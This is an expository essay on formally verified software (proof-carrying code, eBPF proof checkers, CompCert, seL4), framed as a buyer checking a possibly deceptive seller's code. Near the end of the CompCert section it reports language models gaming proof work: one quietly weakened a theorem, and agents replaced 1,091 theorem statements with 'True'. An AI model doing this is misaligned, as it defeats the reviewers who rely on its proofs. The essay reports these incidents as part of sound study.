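The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it, and sometimes a programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic to the prover.

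Necula and Lee compared their filters with three existing methods on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter one instruction at a time and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about 10 times slower. The filters with proofs ran about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts extra instructions to keep memory accesses within a permitted area. They were also faster than filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3, a programming language whose compiler adds checks where it cannot rule out an error.

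The proof must be checked before the filter can run, so the filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. Including the proof check, the TCP filter became faster than the BPF version after 1,200 packets, the Modula-3 version after 10,500 and the fault-isolation version after 28,000. At the roughly 1,000 packets per second on that network, this took about 1, 11 and 28 seconds.

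Some of the speed came from careful hand-written assembly code rather than from the proofs. The comparison with software fault isolation is the fairest because it used the same assembly code with checks inserted. Necula and Lee also considered having a trusted compiler sign its output. They expected signatures to be faster to check, but a signature shows only where code came from, so an unsafe program can still have a valid one.

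### Longer programs and shorter proofs

Loops make proofs harder because the generator can't just work back from the last line. The author has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the start of the loop. Necula and Lee tried this with a 39-instruction checksum routine and had to write the invariant by hand because their prover couldn't find it. The file was 1,610 bytes, and the check took 3.6 milliseconds.

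Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program. At each test, the formula has to cover both branches, and each branch may include the whole rest of the program. Twenty tests in a row can produce about a million copies of the last part in the formula. Necula and Lee did not run into this with their small examples. For long programs, they suggested adding invariants between sections so that each section needs only its own short proof.

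A certifying compiler removes most of the manual work by producing a proof along with the machine code. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) describes one for Java that proves type safety, meaning that the program uses each piece of data only in the ways its type allows. Java already requires this of the source program, so the compiler has the information it needs for the proof. The recipient doesn't have to trust the compiler, because if a bug makes the machine code unsafe, no valid proof exists and the check fails. CompCert instead relies on one proof about the compiler that covers every program it translates.

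Necula and Rahul made the proofs much smaller in 2001 by leaving out everything the checker could reconstruct. The checker searches for the proof, and whenever several rules might apply, it reads which one to use from an accompanying file, which they called an oracle. A proof of twenty steps with ten possible rules at each step needs four bits per step, so its oracle takes 10 bytes. A falsified oracle can only make the search fail, because the checker still applies every rule itself. For machine code compiled from Java, the oracles averaged 12 per cent of the size of the code, about 30 times smaller than earlier proofs. However, the checker has to do more, so there is more code to trust.

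### Trusting the rules

The kernel still relies on the verification-condition generator, the axioms and the checker. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, pointed out that the generator in one commercial system had 23,000 lines of C. A bug there could make the recipient check a proof of the wrong formula. Such systems also had built-in typing rules. Under one of these, if x is the address of a pair, the first item is at x and the second at x + 1. If a designer had written x + 2 by mistake, a deceiver could have used the rule to "prove" that a program reads only its own data when it reads something else. People had checked such rules by hand, sometimes only in a simplified version.

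Appel's alternative, foundational proof-carrying code, starts from a general mathematical logic and a definition of what each machine instruction does. It has no separate generator, and anyone who uses a typing rule must prove it from those definitions. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built a version for the Sparc processor with a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. They cite an estimate that early web browsers with Java had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain about twelve such bugs and the smaller one about one, although the rate may well differ for such different programs.

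The definition of safety, which is separate from the checker, takes up 1,865 of those 2,700 lines, and more than half of it describes what the Sparc's instructions do. Appel and colleagues warn that a wrong definition there leads to a proof of the wrong theorem, however accurate the checker is. The recipient must also control the list of axioms, because a deceiver who can add an axiom can prove anything.

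The smaller trusted base means more work for the code's author. According to *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, foundational proofs are much harder to construct. The textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the method as putting almost the entire burden on the producer.

### Proof checking in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter). A part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Its analysis is kept simple, so it also rejects many safe programs. Suppose a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes n bytes, and the second starts at byte n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it can't go past the end. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, and records only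 that each is between 0 and 800. By that calculation the record could end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed set of changes to Linux, adds proofs for such cases. When the verifier cannot show that an access is safe, the kernel writes a formula that is true if the program reaches that point and the access is unsafe. An automatic solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true. If it succeeds, it returns a proof, which the kernel checks before continuing. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker about 5,000. With Sun's system, BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proof, at 8.4 megabytes, took up to about 3 seconds to check.

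Sun argued that the checker was easy to maintain because each of its 50 rules can be understood separately. His tests found no memory errors. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, then tried to prove a checker for the same proofs correct and found 13 bugs in Sun's. At some steps, Sun's checker accepted any equation without checking it, and these steps made up 7.2 per cent of all steps in the proofs for one set of test programs.

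Another bug came from a rule that is correct for ordinary integers but can fail in computer arithmetic. Under this rule, y × a is less than x × a exactly when either y < x and a is positive, or y > x and a is negative. In 8 bits, 64 × 2 wraps around from 128 to −128. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the left side becomes −128 < 0, which is true. The right side is false, because a is positive but y is greater than x. The rule thus equates a true statement with a false one, which makes it possible to prove anything. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step proof that "refutes" every formula, including one that is always true, and a Linux kernel with Sun's checker accepted it.

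The proposed changes allowed only privileged users to supply proofs, which limits who could have exploited the bugs. A buyer who accepts proofs from any seller lacks this protection against a deceiver who knows about the false rule.

Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the formula can never be true. They also proved that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. Without this limit, a hostile user could stall the kernel with a small file that takes extremely long to check. Keel sets a budget when it starts and rejects the proof if the budget runs out. It checks 98.6 per cent of proofs in about 12 to 13 microseconds and is 1.3 times as fast as Sun's checker overall.

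Keel has about 6,600 lines of C code, and the proof that this code matches its mathematical description has 52,398 lines. Language models helped write the code and the proofs, and Lean checked every proof. The trusted base still includes the C compiler, a small program that prints the C code, and the part of the Linux verifier that writes the formula. It also includes the definitions of computer arithmetic and of how the rest of the kernel behaves.

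In Sun's design, the kernel requires a proof only when its own analysis fails. An older project, ExoBPF, tried to use proofs more widely, but Cai and colleagues report that the proofs became very large and its developers gave up. *VEP* (2025) describes tools that use programmers' annotations to verify programs and then recheck the result on the compiled code. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, proposes a checker that receives the loop invariants with the program, so it does not have to find them. An early prototype handles some eBPF programs. Fink describes the safety policy as a central problem because it must cover every service the kernel offers these programs and change whenever those services change.

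### A price rule in place of memory safety

Necula and Lee's method can also handle the claim "rejects every price below 60". The buyer adds a postcondition to the policy. Suppose the price arrives in register r1 and the program leaves its answer in r0, with 0 for REJECT and 1 for ACCEPT. The postcondition is then "if r1 < 60, r0 = 0". The honest seller's program might look like this:

```
1      SUBQ r1, 60, r2    r2 = price - 60
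2      AND  r0, 0, r0     r0 = 0 (REJECT)
3      BLT  r2, L1        if r2 is negative, skip to L1
4      ADDQ r0, 1, r0     r0 = 1 (ACCEPT)
5  L1: RET                finish
```

If the program skips line 4, it rejects the offer and the postcondition holds. If it runs line 4, it accepts, so the seller must prove that it never runs line 4 when the price is below 60. For a price from 0 to 59, subtracting 60 gives a negative number, so the program skips line 4. The deceptive program still has no valid proof, because its checksum exception adds another path to ACCEPT.

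The proof also requires the buyer to define what counts as a price. If r1 can hold negative numbers, its lowest value is −2^63, and subtracting 60 from that wraps around to a large positive number, so the program would accept a hugely negative price. The seller can't complete the proof until the program handles this case or the precondition rules it out.

The buyer should also keep the memory rules, because a program that can write anywhere might overwrite its own instructions, including the one that contains the 60.

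The seller has to write the proof. A certifying compiler can prove memory safety for many programs because the source language already guarantees it, but no general-purpose language guarantees a minimum price. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a proposal for AI agents that exchange code, notes that proving exactly what a program computes almost always takes its author significant extra work and often depends on insights that other programmers lack. An automatic prover could probably handle the five instructions above. For a program that calculates its minimum price from a long negotiation, the seller would have to supply loop invariants and explain how earlier messages affect the price.

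The Linux kernel runs the same code that it has checked, whereas a seller could show the buyer one program and run another. The buyer could prevent this by running the program themselves, but they could then privately try one price after another to find the lowest price the program accepts. This does the seller no harm if the minimum is public and the program always applies it, but it would reveal a secret minimum.

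*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes an exchange closer to Necula and Lee's original, in which agents sell each other useful programs and the buyer checks the accompanying proof before running the code. This could work even between competitors, although the paper acknowledges that choosing the right specification remains hard.

Most sellers would rather write such a proof about source code than about machine instructions. The buyer then needs either a certifying compiler that translates the proof along with the program or a verified compiler.

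## CompCert: a compiler proved to preserve what the source says

A seller who has proved that the source code rejects every price below 60 still has to compile it, and a compiler that has been tampered with can put the exception back. Thompson demonstrated this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a C compiler to insert a back door whenever it compiled "login", the Unix command that logs users in. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found the change, so he also made the compiler insert it whenever it compiled a new version of itself.

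A deceptive seller could do the same in four steps:

1. Add two tests to the compiler's source. When the compiler meets the price-60 program, it adds a line that accepts 30. When it meets its own source, it adds both tests.
2. Compile the altered source, which produces an infected compiler.
3. Throw the altered source away and put the original back.
4. Compile the original source with the infected compiler. The new compiler is infected too, although its source is clean.

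A buyer who then reads the source of both the program and the compiler finds nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level verification protects a user from untrusted code, and a proof about the source is one form of source-level verification.

### What the theorem promises

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of semantic preservation, meaning that the compiled code behaves only in ways the source program allows. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the version for PowerPC processors, which Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified in Coq (now Rocq).

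The theorem concerns behaviours. A behaviour is the complete record of a program's inputs and outputs, together with how the run ends: the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something that has no defined meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. For the seller's program, the inputs are offers and the outputs are answers. Running time is not part of the record. Write S ⇓ B for "program S runs with behaviour B", and Comp(S) = OK(C) for "the compiler turns source S into code C without reporting an error". The theorem is:

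If the compiler successfully translates any source program S into compiled code C (Comp(S) = OK(C)), and S has an observable behavior B that does not go wrong (S ⇓ B), then C also has behavior B (C ⇓ B).

If the compiler produces code and the source has a well-defined behaviour, the code has the same behaviour. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem rules out silently wrong code, but only testing can show whether the compiler is useful.

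The buyer cares more about the reverse, that the compiled code does nothing else. This follows because Leroy's theorem covers deterministic programs. Once the buyer's response to each answer is fixed, the source and the compiled code each have exactly one behaviour. If the source's behaviour is well-defined, the theorem guarantees that the compiled code behaves the same way, so the compiler can't have added a back door that accepts 30.

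Leroy doesn't require the source and the compiled code to behave identically in every case, because ordinary optimisation would break that rule. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may remove the division, so only the source goes wrong.

### Fourteen passes, one proof each

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages between C and assembly language (machine instructions in readable form). Each language has its own formal definition, and each pass has its own proof. Most of these proofs use a simulation argument, which starts by defining when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. The proof then shows that the two programs start in matching states, and that from matching states, every step of the original corresponds to steps of the translation that have the same inputs and outputs and lead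 to matching states again. The two programs therefore have the same inputs and outputs for the whole run.

Defining "match" is usually the hard part. A program in one intermediate language can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers. The register allocation pass decides which variable goes where. Suppose t1 holds the price, t2 the minimum and t3 the answer. The program doesn't read the price again after the comparison, so t1 and t3 can share a register. Writing the answer destroys the price, and t1 may no longer equal the contents of its register. Leroy's definition therefore requires equality only for variables that the program may still read. An instruction then reads the same values in both versions and computes the same result. Writing that result doesn't overwrite another value the program still needs, because two variables needed at the same moment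 never share a register.

Joining the passes is easy by comparison. If the first pass turns S into I and the second turns I into C, then S ⇓ B implies I ⇓ B, which implies C ⇓ B. The same reasoning extends to all 14 passes.

### Adding the seller's proof

Let Spec(B) mean that in behaviour B, every offer below 60 gets the answer REJECT. The seller proves that the source never goes wrong and that each of its behaviours satisfies Spec. The buyer can then reason as follows:

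1. Take any behaviour B of the compiled code.
2. The source never goes wrong, so by CompCert's theorem B is also a behaviour of the source.
3. The seller has proved Spec for every behaviour of the source, so B satisfies Spec.

The compiled code therefore rejects every price below 60. The same three steps work for any other specification about inputs and outputs, so the seller can reason about the C source without examining the machine instructions.

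### Programs with undefined behaviour

Step 2 fails if the source program can perform an operation whose result C leaves undefined. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard. When a program performs one of them, the standard allows the compiled code to do anything, so a deceiver could use undefined behaviour to hide an exception to the commitment.

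One kind is signed overflow, which occurs when a calculation gives a number too large or too small for its type. An "int" usually holds numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Older programmers often expect a larger result to wrap around to the negative end, but GNU's *Integer Overflow* warns that the standard leaves overflow undefined and that programs that rely on wrapping may fail on many modern systems.

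Here is a C version of the seller's program. It adds a surcharge, taken from earlier messages, to the minimum of 60:

```
int respond(int surcharge, int price) {
    if (surcharge < 0) return REJECT;
    int minimum = 60 + surcharge;
    if (minimum < 60) return REJECT;    /* the sum wrapped around */
    if (price < minimum) return REJECT;
    return ACCEPT;
}
```

With a surcharge of 2,147,483,600, the sum is 2,147,483,660, which is 13 too large. If it wraps around, the minimum becomes −2,147,483,636, so the fourth line rejects the offer. A seller who assumes wrap-around can prove that the program never accepts a price below 60.

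A standard C compiler may delete the fourth line. The surcharge isn't negative at that point, and a program without undefined behaviour never overflows, so the compiler can assume that the minimum is at least 60 and the test is redundant. The compiled code then computes a minimum of −2,147,483,636 and accepts 30 because it is not below that number. The compiler has followed the standard, and the seller can truthfully say that the source contains a check. Yang and colleagues report that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler treated "x + 1 > x" as always true while also computing the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. They also mention a compiler that used a similar freedom, which applies when a number is shifted by too many bits, to turn a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

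CompCert's manual defines signed overflow as wrapping around, so the check in this program has a definite meaning and the compiled code keeps it. The seller's proof carries over to a binary built with CompCert but not to one built with GCC from the same source. A buyer has to know which definition of C the proof uses and whether the compiler follows it.

The seller can close the gap for every compiler by proving that no signed calculation overflows, meaning that each exact result fits within the range of its type. That proof fails for the program above. It succeeds if the seller replaces the fourth line with a test, placed before the addition, that rejects any surcharge over 1,000, because the sum then lies between 60 and 1,060.

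CompCert still has undefined behaviour of its own, including reads and writes outside an array. A deceiver who knows that the buyer will use CompCert could write this:

```
int record[10];
int minimum = 60;

int respond(int n, int price) {
    record[n] = price;
    if (price < minimum) return REJECT;
    return ACCEPT;
}
```

Here n is the number of messages exchanged so far, and the array has places 0 to 9. If the seller sends ten messages of small talk before the buyer offers 30, the program writes 30 into place 10, which doesn't exist. In the finished binary, "minimum" may lie directly after the array, and a seller who controls the linking can make sure it does. If it does, the write changes the minimum to 30, and the program accepts the offer.

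CompCert's definition of C keeps the array and the minimum in separate blocks of memory, so the write to place 10 goes wrong and the source returns no answer. The seller can therefore prove that whenever the source returns an answer to an offer below 60, the answer is REJECT. That theorem is true, and CompCert has compiled the program correctly, but the binary still accepts 30. The buyer must also demand a proof that the source never goes wrong, which here means that n is always between 0 and 9. The seller can't supply that proof without adding a check on n.

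In the current form of the theorem, as stated in *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the compiled code must match the source until the source performs an undefined operation, and may do anything after that. This gives little protection in a bargain where the seller can choose when the undefined operation happens.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for errors in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the others, that compiler was probably at fault. This works only if the program has a single correct result, so Csmith avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and doesn't rely on choices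 that the C standard leaves to the compiler.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 new bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux had one of these bugs. When x had a signed one-byte type and y an unsigned one, the compiled test of whether x is greater than y returned true for x = 1 and y = 255. If x held a price and y a minimum, the compiled code would accept a price of 1 against a minimum of 255, though the source says to reject it. A deceiver who knows of such a bug doesn't need Thompson's trick. He can write honest-looking source, prove it correct and use the bug in a respectable compiler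 to produce a program that behaves differently.

CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues gave it about six years of processor time and found two groups of wrong-code bugs, both outside the part that the proof covered:

- Six were in the unverified front end, the part that reads C and prepares it for the verified passes. One made the comparison "−1 <= (1 && x)" false when it should be true. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of this stage.
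- Two produced a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal definition of PowerPC assembly language did not mention the limit. The assembler, which turns assembly language into binary code, rejected the instruction.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no errors in CompCert's optimising passes, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

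This is good evidence about accidental errors but weaker evidence about attacks, because a deceiver doesn't choose programs at random. Csmith also never generated strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so six years of testing didn't check how CompCert handled them.

### What the buyer still trusts

Monniaux and Boulmé, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined where an error could still lead to wrong code. They start with Coq, in which users have found about one critical bug a year. They consider it very unlikely that such a bug has affected CompCert, because its designers would not exploit one on purpose and an accidental exploit would have to escape inspection and testing.

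That argument protects the buyer only because the seller did not write CompCert. But the seller wrote the proof about the source, so if the same checker tests that proof, the buyer should expect the seller to deliberately exploit a flaw in the checker. Coq also lets an author switch off some of its safety checks, and with one of them off, the author can prove a false statement in about three lines. Coq's separate checker, coqchk, can list the checks an author has switched off. CompCert's developers have switched off none of them. A buyer should run coqchk on the seller's proof too.

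The verified parts of CompCert are written in Coq's own programming language. A tool translates them into OCaml, a step called extraction, and the OCaml compiler then produces the executable. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no fault in extraction that would make CompCert produce wrong code, but they add that CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the tool, so it gets little testing elsewhere.

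The proof and the executable can disagree when the verified code calls an OCaml function. Coq assumes that a function always gives the same result for the same input. If the OCaml function is a counter that goes up by one each time it is called, Coq can prove that two calls return equal numbers, but the numbers will differ when the program runs. CompCert does call outside functions, including one that helps with register allocation, but its developers never assume as an axiom that such a function behaves in a particular way.

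Thompson's attack is still possible at this stage. An infected OCaml compiler could put a back door into CompCert's executable, and the proof would not detect it because the proof covers only the Coq functions. One defence is diverse double-compiling, in which the user builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one bit by bit.

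*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists more trusted parts near the end of compilation. Unverified OCaml code expands shorthand instructions, such as those that copy blocks of memory, into real ones. CompCert's conventions for passing data between functions must also match those of the compiler that built the system's libraries. Leroy adds the assembler and the linker, which combines separately compiled pieces into one file. If the buyer runs all of these on their own machine, the seller can't replace them but can still write source code that triggers a bug in one.

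Leroy considers the formal definitions of the languages perhaps the most delicate part, since nobody can prove that a definition of C matches the standard and programmers' understanding of C. The buyer can avoid much of this problem if the seller's proof uses CompCert's own definition of C and applies to the output of CompCert's front end. The two theorems together are then only about the assembly code and the specification, so a mistake in the definition of C can't make the conclusion false. Such a proof would have exposed any of the six bugs Csmith found in the front end that mattered to the specification, because the wrong comparison was already present in that output. The buyer still relies on the definition of assembly language, which can also be wrong, as the missing 16-bit limit shows.

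### Checking a single compilation

Translation validation checks each translation after it happens, instead of proving the compiler correct for every program. A second program, the validator, receives the source and the compiled code and accepts the translation only if it can establish that the compiled code preserves the source's meaning. Neither the compiler nor the person who ran it then needs to be trusted.

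The validator may contain bugs of its own, so Leroy asks for a proof about it:

For all S and C: if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves the meaning of S.

With such a proof, an unverified compiler followed by the validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. But no validator can recognise every correct translation, so the validator will sometimes reject correct code.

CompCert uses this method in register allocation. Assigning variables to registers well is a form of graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. Good solutions are hard to find, and a sophisticated solver is hard to prove correct. CompCert therefore leaves the search to unverified code and uses a small verified function to check the resulting assignment, which serves as a certificate, like the result of the sorting-network search. The function confirms that no two variables share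 a register if the program needs both at once, that no variable takes a register reserved for something else at that moment, and that each variable has the right kind of register. Compilation stops if any check fails.

CompCert's theorem applies when Comp(S) = OK(C), and a seller who sends S and C and claims to have used CompCert has not shown that this condition holds. The buyer should run CompCert on the seller's source and either use the resulting binary or compare it with the one the seller supplied. An exact comparison also needs the same versions of the compiler, assembler, linker and libraries. Even then, the binaries might differ without any tampering, since Monniaux and Boulmé think that some leftover data inside CompCert's register allocator could perhaps change its choices. With a verified validator for the whole translation, the buyer could instead check the seller's binary directly,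 however the seller had made it.

The buyer should get CompCert from its developers, not from the seller. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which describes CompCert's use in control software for nuclear plants, notes that Rocq rechecks the whole proof each time someone builds the compiler from source. The engineers also avoid all CompCert extensions that the proof doesn't cover, a sensible rule for a counterparty as well.

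The buyer doesn't have to read the program for any of this, but does need a copy of the source. Even a perfect match between source and binary doesn't show that the seller's machine is running that binary.

### What the proof cost

The version of CompCert that Leroy described took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14 per cent define the compiler and 10 per cent define the languages. The other 76 per cent are proof, more than five lines for every line of compiler. The system has since grown, and the part of version 3.17 that Wang and colleagues studied has 149,038 lines.

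In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran 7 per cent slower on average than with GCC's first level of optimisation and 12 per cent slower than with its second. They were more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Compiling took at most about twice as long as with GCC's first level. Leroy cautioned that his set of test programs was small. A slowdown of this size hardly matters for a program that answers price offers, and neither party has to repeat the three years of work.

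Verifying a compiler for another language or adding a new optimisation takes a lot of further proof work, which language models have made much quicker. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The pass rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. The model produced a 7,783-line proof in about 96 hours under her guidance and review. Human experts had needed several months for a 5,294-line proof about a similar pass.

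The model had that earlier proof as a template. When she first asked it to complete an abandoned partial proof instead, it got stuck. The new theorem is also limited to programs that finish. Proofs that a program which runs forever still does so after translation usually show that the translated program takes at least as many steps. That method fails here because this pass can reduce three steps to two, and the model correctly found a counterexample. Such a theorem would not cover a seller's program that waits for offers indefinitely.

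Earlier, when the model ran into the difficulty with programs that don't finish, it had quietly removed the relevant condition from the theorem and proved the easier statement, which would worry a counterparty more. Rocq accepted the proof because it was a correct proof of the weakened theorem. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when she reached the top-level theorem.

In a larger project by Wang and colleagues, one expert directed many language-model agents working in parallel and moved the verified part of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on their list. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler without breaking its main theorem. On 29 small programs, code from its Lean version ran 11.7 per cent faster than code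 from the original CompCert, and code from its Rocq version ran 2.3 per cent faster. The model made a single attempt with each system, and part of the difference was there before it started.

Using the new compiler also requires trusting new components, including Lean's compiler and an unverified link to the parts of CompCert that remain in OCaml. No theorem shows that the Lean definitions mean the same as the Rocq ones, so Wang and colleagues rely on reviews and tests. In the tests, both compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs. The first review, before the large-scale proof work began, found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had replaced with "True". The files had still built without errors because "True" can be proved in one step.

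## seL4 and lean-zip: how far down a proof reaches

A correctly compiled program can still break its commitment if other software on the machine interferes with it. The price-60 program keeps its minimum in memory, and a process that can write to that memory can change 60 to 30 just before an offer arrives. Another process could wait for the program to answer REJECT and send the buyer ACCEPT instead. The seller's proof doesn't rule out either attack, because it assumes that only the program's own instructions change its memory and that its answers reach the buyer intact.

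The operating system's kernel keeps processes apart, and since it has full control of the machine, a single bug in it can undo that separation. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to a few basic services such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in Isabelle that seL4's C code behaves as specified (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, 2014).

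### From the specification to the C code

The central proof establishes refinement, which means that a more abstract description allows everything the program can do. For example, a description might let the kernel run any program that is ready, while the C code always picks the ready program that has waited longest. The code refines the description because it always makes a permitted choice.

seL4's proof links three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Klein and colleagues produced it by writing a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translating that automatically into Isabelle. The third level is the C code, which they wrote by hand for speed. They proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and that the executable specification refines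 the abstract one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification too.

Most of the work on the seL4 proof went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every request. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type, even when the kernel deletes an object and reuses its memory for something else. The proof has more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

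If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel never crashes, every request finishes, and no program can subvert it by sending it malformed requests.

### Keeping the seller's other software out

Programs on seL4 need a capability for almost everything they do. A capability is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use a particular object in a particular way, such as reading one page of memory. Since a running system contains thousands of objects, Klein and colleagues group them under labels and write a policy that lists what access each label may have to the others.

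For the price-60 program, three labels might be enough. "Commitment" covers the program and its memory, "Network" covers the driver that carries messages, and "Clerk" covers the rest of the seller's software. Network may exchange messages with Commitment, and Clerk has no authority over it at all. Two theorems then protect the program's memory:

- Integrity: while a program runs, it changes only what the policy allows it to change.
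- Authority confinement: no program ever gains more authority than the policy lists.

The integrity theorem implies that nothing Clerk does in one step can alter Commitment's memory. Authority confinement implies that the policy still describes the system afterwards, so the same argument applies to every later step, whatever code Clerk runs. The buyer must still read the policy, because the theorems also hold for a policy that lets Clerk write to Commitment's memory.

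Integrity doesn't protect an answer after it leaves the program, because the network driver handles it and could change REJECT to ACCEPT. The program can guard against this by signing its answers with a secret key. The driver can then still lose or delay an answer, but it can't forge one as long as the key stays secret.

seL4 has a confidentiality theorem for that purpose. Because reading leaves no trace, the theorem compares two possible runs. Take two states of the machine that differ only in Commitment's key and let Clerk run from each. If Clerk's part of the machine ends up the same in both cases, Clerk has learned nothing about the key.

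Refinement alone doesn't preserve confidentiality. Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that allows a public variable to become either 0 or 1. A program that always sets the variable to the opposite of a secret bit refines this specification, but anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. Klein and colleagues had to remove such free choices from seL4's specification before they could prove confidentiality. They also changed the scheduler to give each group of programs its turn in a fixed order, so that nobody could learn anything from whose turn came next.

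### Checking the compiled kernel

These theorems were about C code, which GCC, an unverified compiler, translated into the binary. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein report that they tried CompCert but weren't satisfied, because its definition of C might differ from the one in seL4's proof, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard to control the hardware. They checked GCC's output instead, a method called translation validation. The kernel had about 9,500 lines of C, and the binary had 11,736 instructions.

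The check has three steps:

1. A tool turns each function in the binary into a mathematical function and proves that the two match, according to a detailed formal model of the ARM processor.
2. Another tool translates this function and the corresponding C function into the same simple language of assignments, tests and calls.
3. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, look for a case where the compiled function does something the C function does not allow. If they show that there is none, the compiled function refines the C function.

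Loops need extra work because the solvers can't check an unlimited number of passes. The tool searches each loop for a point where the variables of the two versions correspond, and proves by induction that they correspond there on every pass. If GCC has replaced a loop of four passes with four copies of its contents, the tool also has to prove that a fifth pass never happens.

At GCC's first optimisation level, the check succeeded for 234 of 260 functions in 59 minutes and skipped the other 26, 21 of which operate the hardware directly. At the second level, which the kernel normally uses, it succeeded for only 145 of 225, mainly because many functions then contained hardware operations that the tool could not handle. Staying at the first level makes the kernel 15 to 20 per cent slower. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, though the seL4 team had already worked around the ones it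 knew about.

This method only requires the binary to match the definition of C used in the proof about the source, so GCC doesn't have to follow the C standard. A buyer could apply the same check to the price-60 program, although the check might fail if the seller's code relies on hardware operations or complicated loops.

The buyer no longer has to trust GCC but must trust the checking tool and the solvers. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c*, a follow-up project, acknowledged that relying on heavily optimised solvers "raises a question of correctness" and aimed to repeat the check inside Isabelle. The worry is reasonable, since *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports cases in which Z3 wrongly declared that a formula had no solution. The check covers only the binary file, so the buyer must also trust whatever loads it into memory.

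### The cost of proving and changing the kernel

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving the C code correct | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to the kernel | 3.4 |
| Checking the binary | 2 |

The correctness proof took about nine times as long as developing the kernel. Nearly half of that time went into general tools, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a team could verify a similar kernel with the same methods in six person-years. Integrity took little effort to prove because they could prove it for the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the result to the code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that in 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C. By 2014, security proofs and other additions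 had brought the proofs and specifications to 480,000 lines.

Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof about that code began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The proof work a later change needs depends on how many invariants it disturbs. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call, also written in a day, needed up to a week of proof. But when Klein and colleagues added a permission that a program could use once to reply to a message, they changed less than 5 per cent of the code and spent about a person-year repairing the proof. A seller who updates the host without doing this work is running a kernel that the proof doesn't cover, so the buyer should ask which version the proof applies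 to.

### Assumptions that a hostile owner can break

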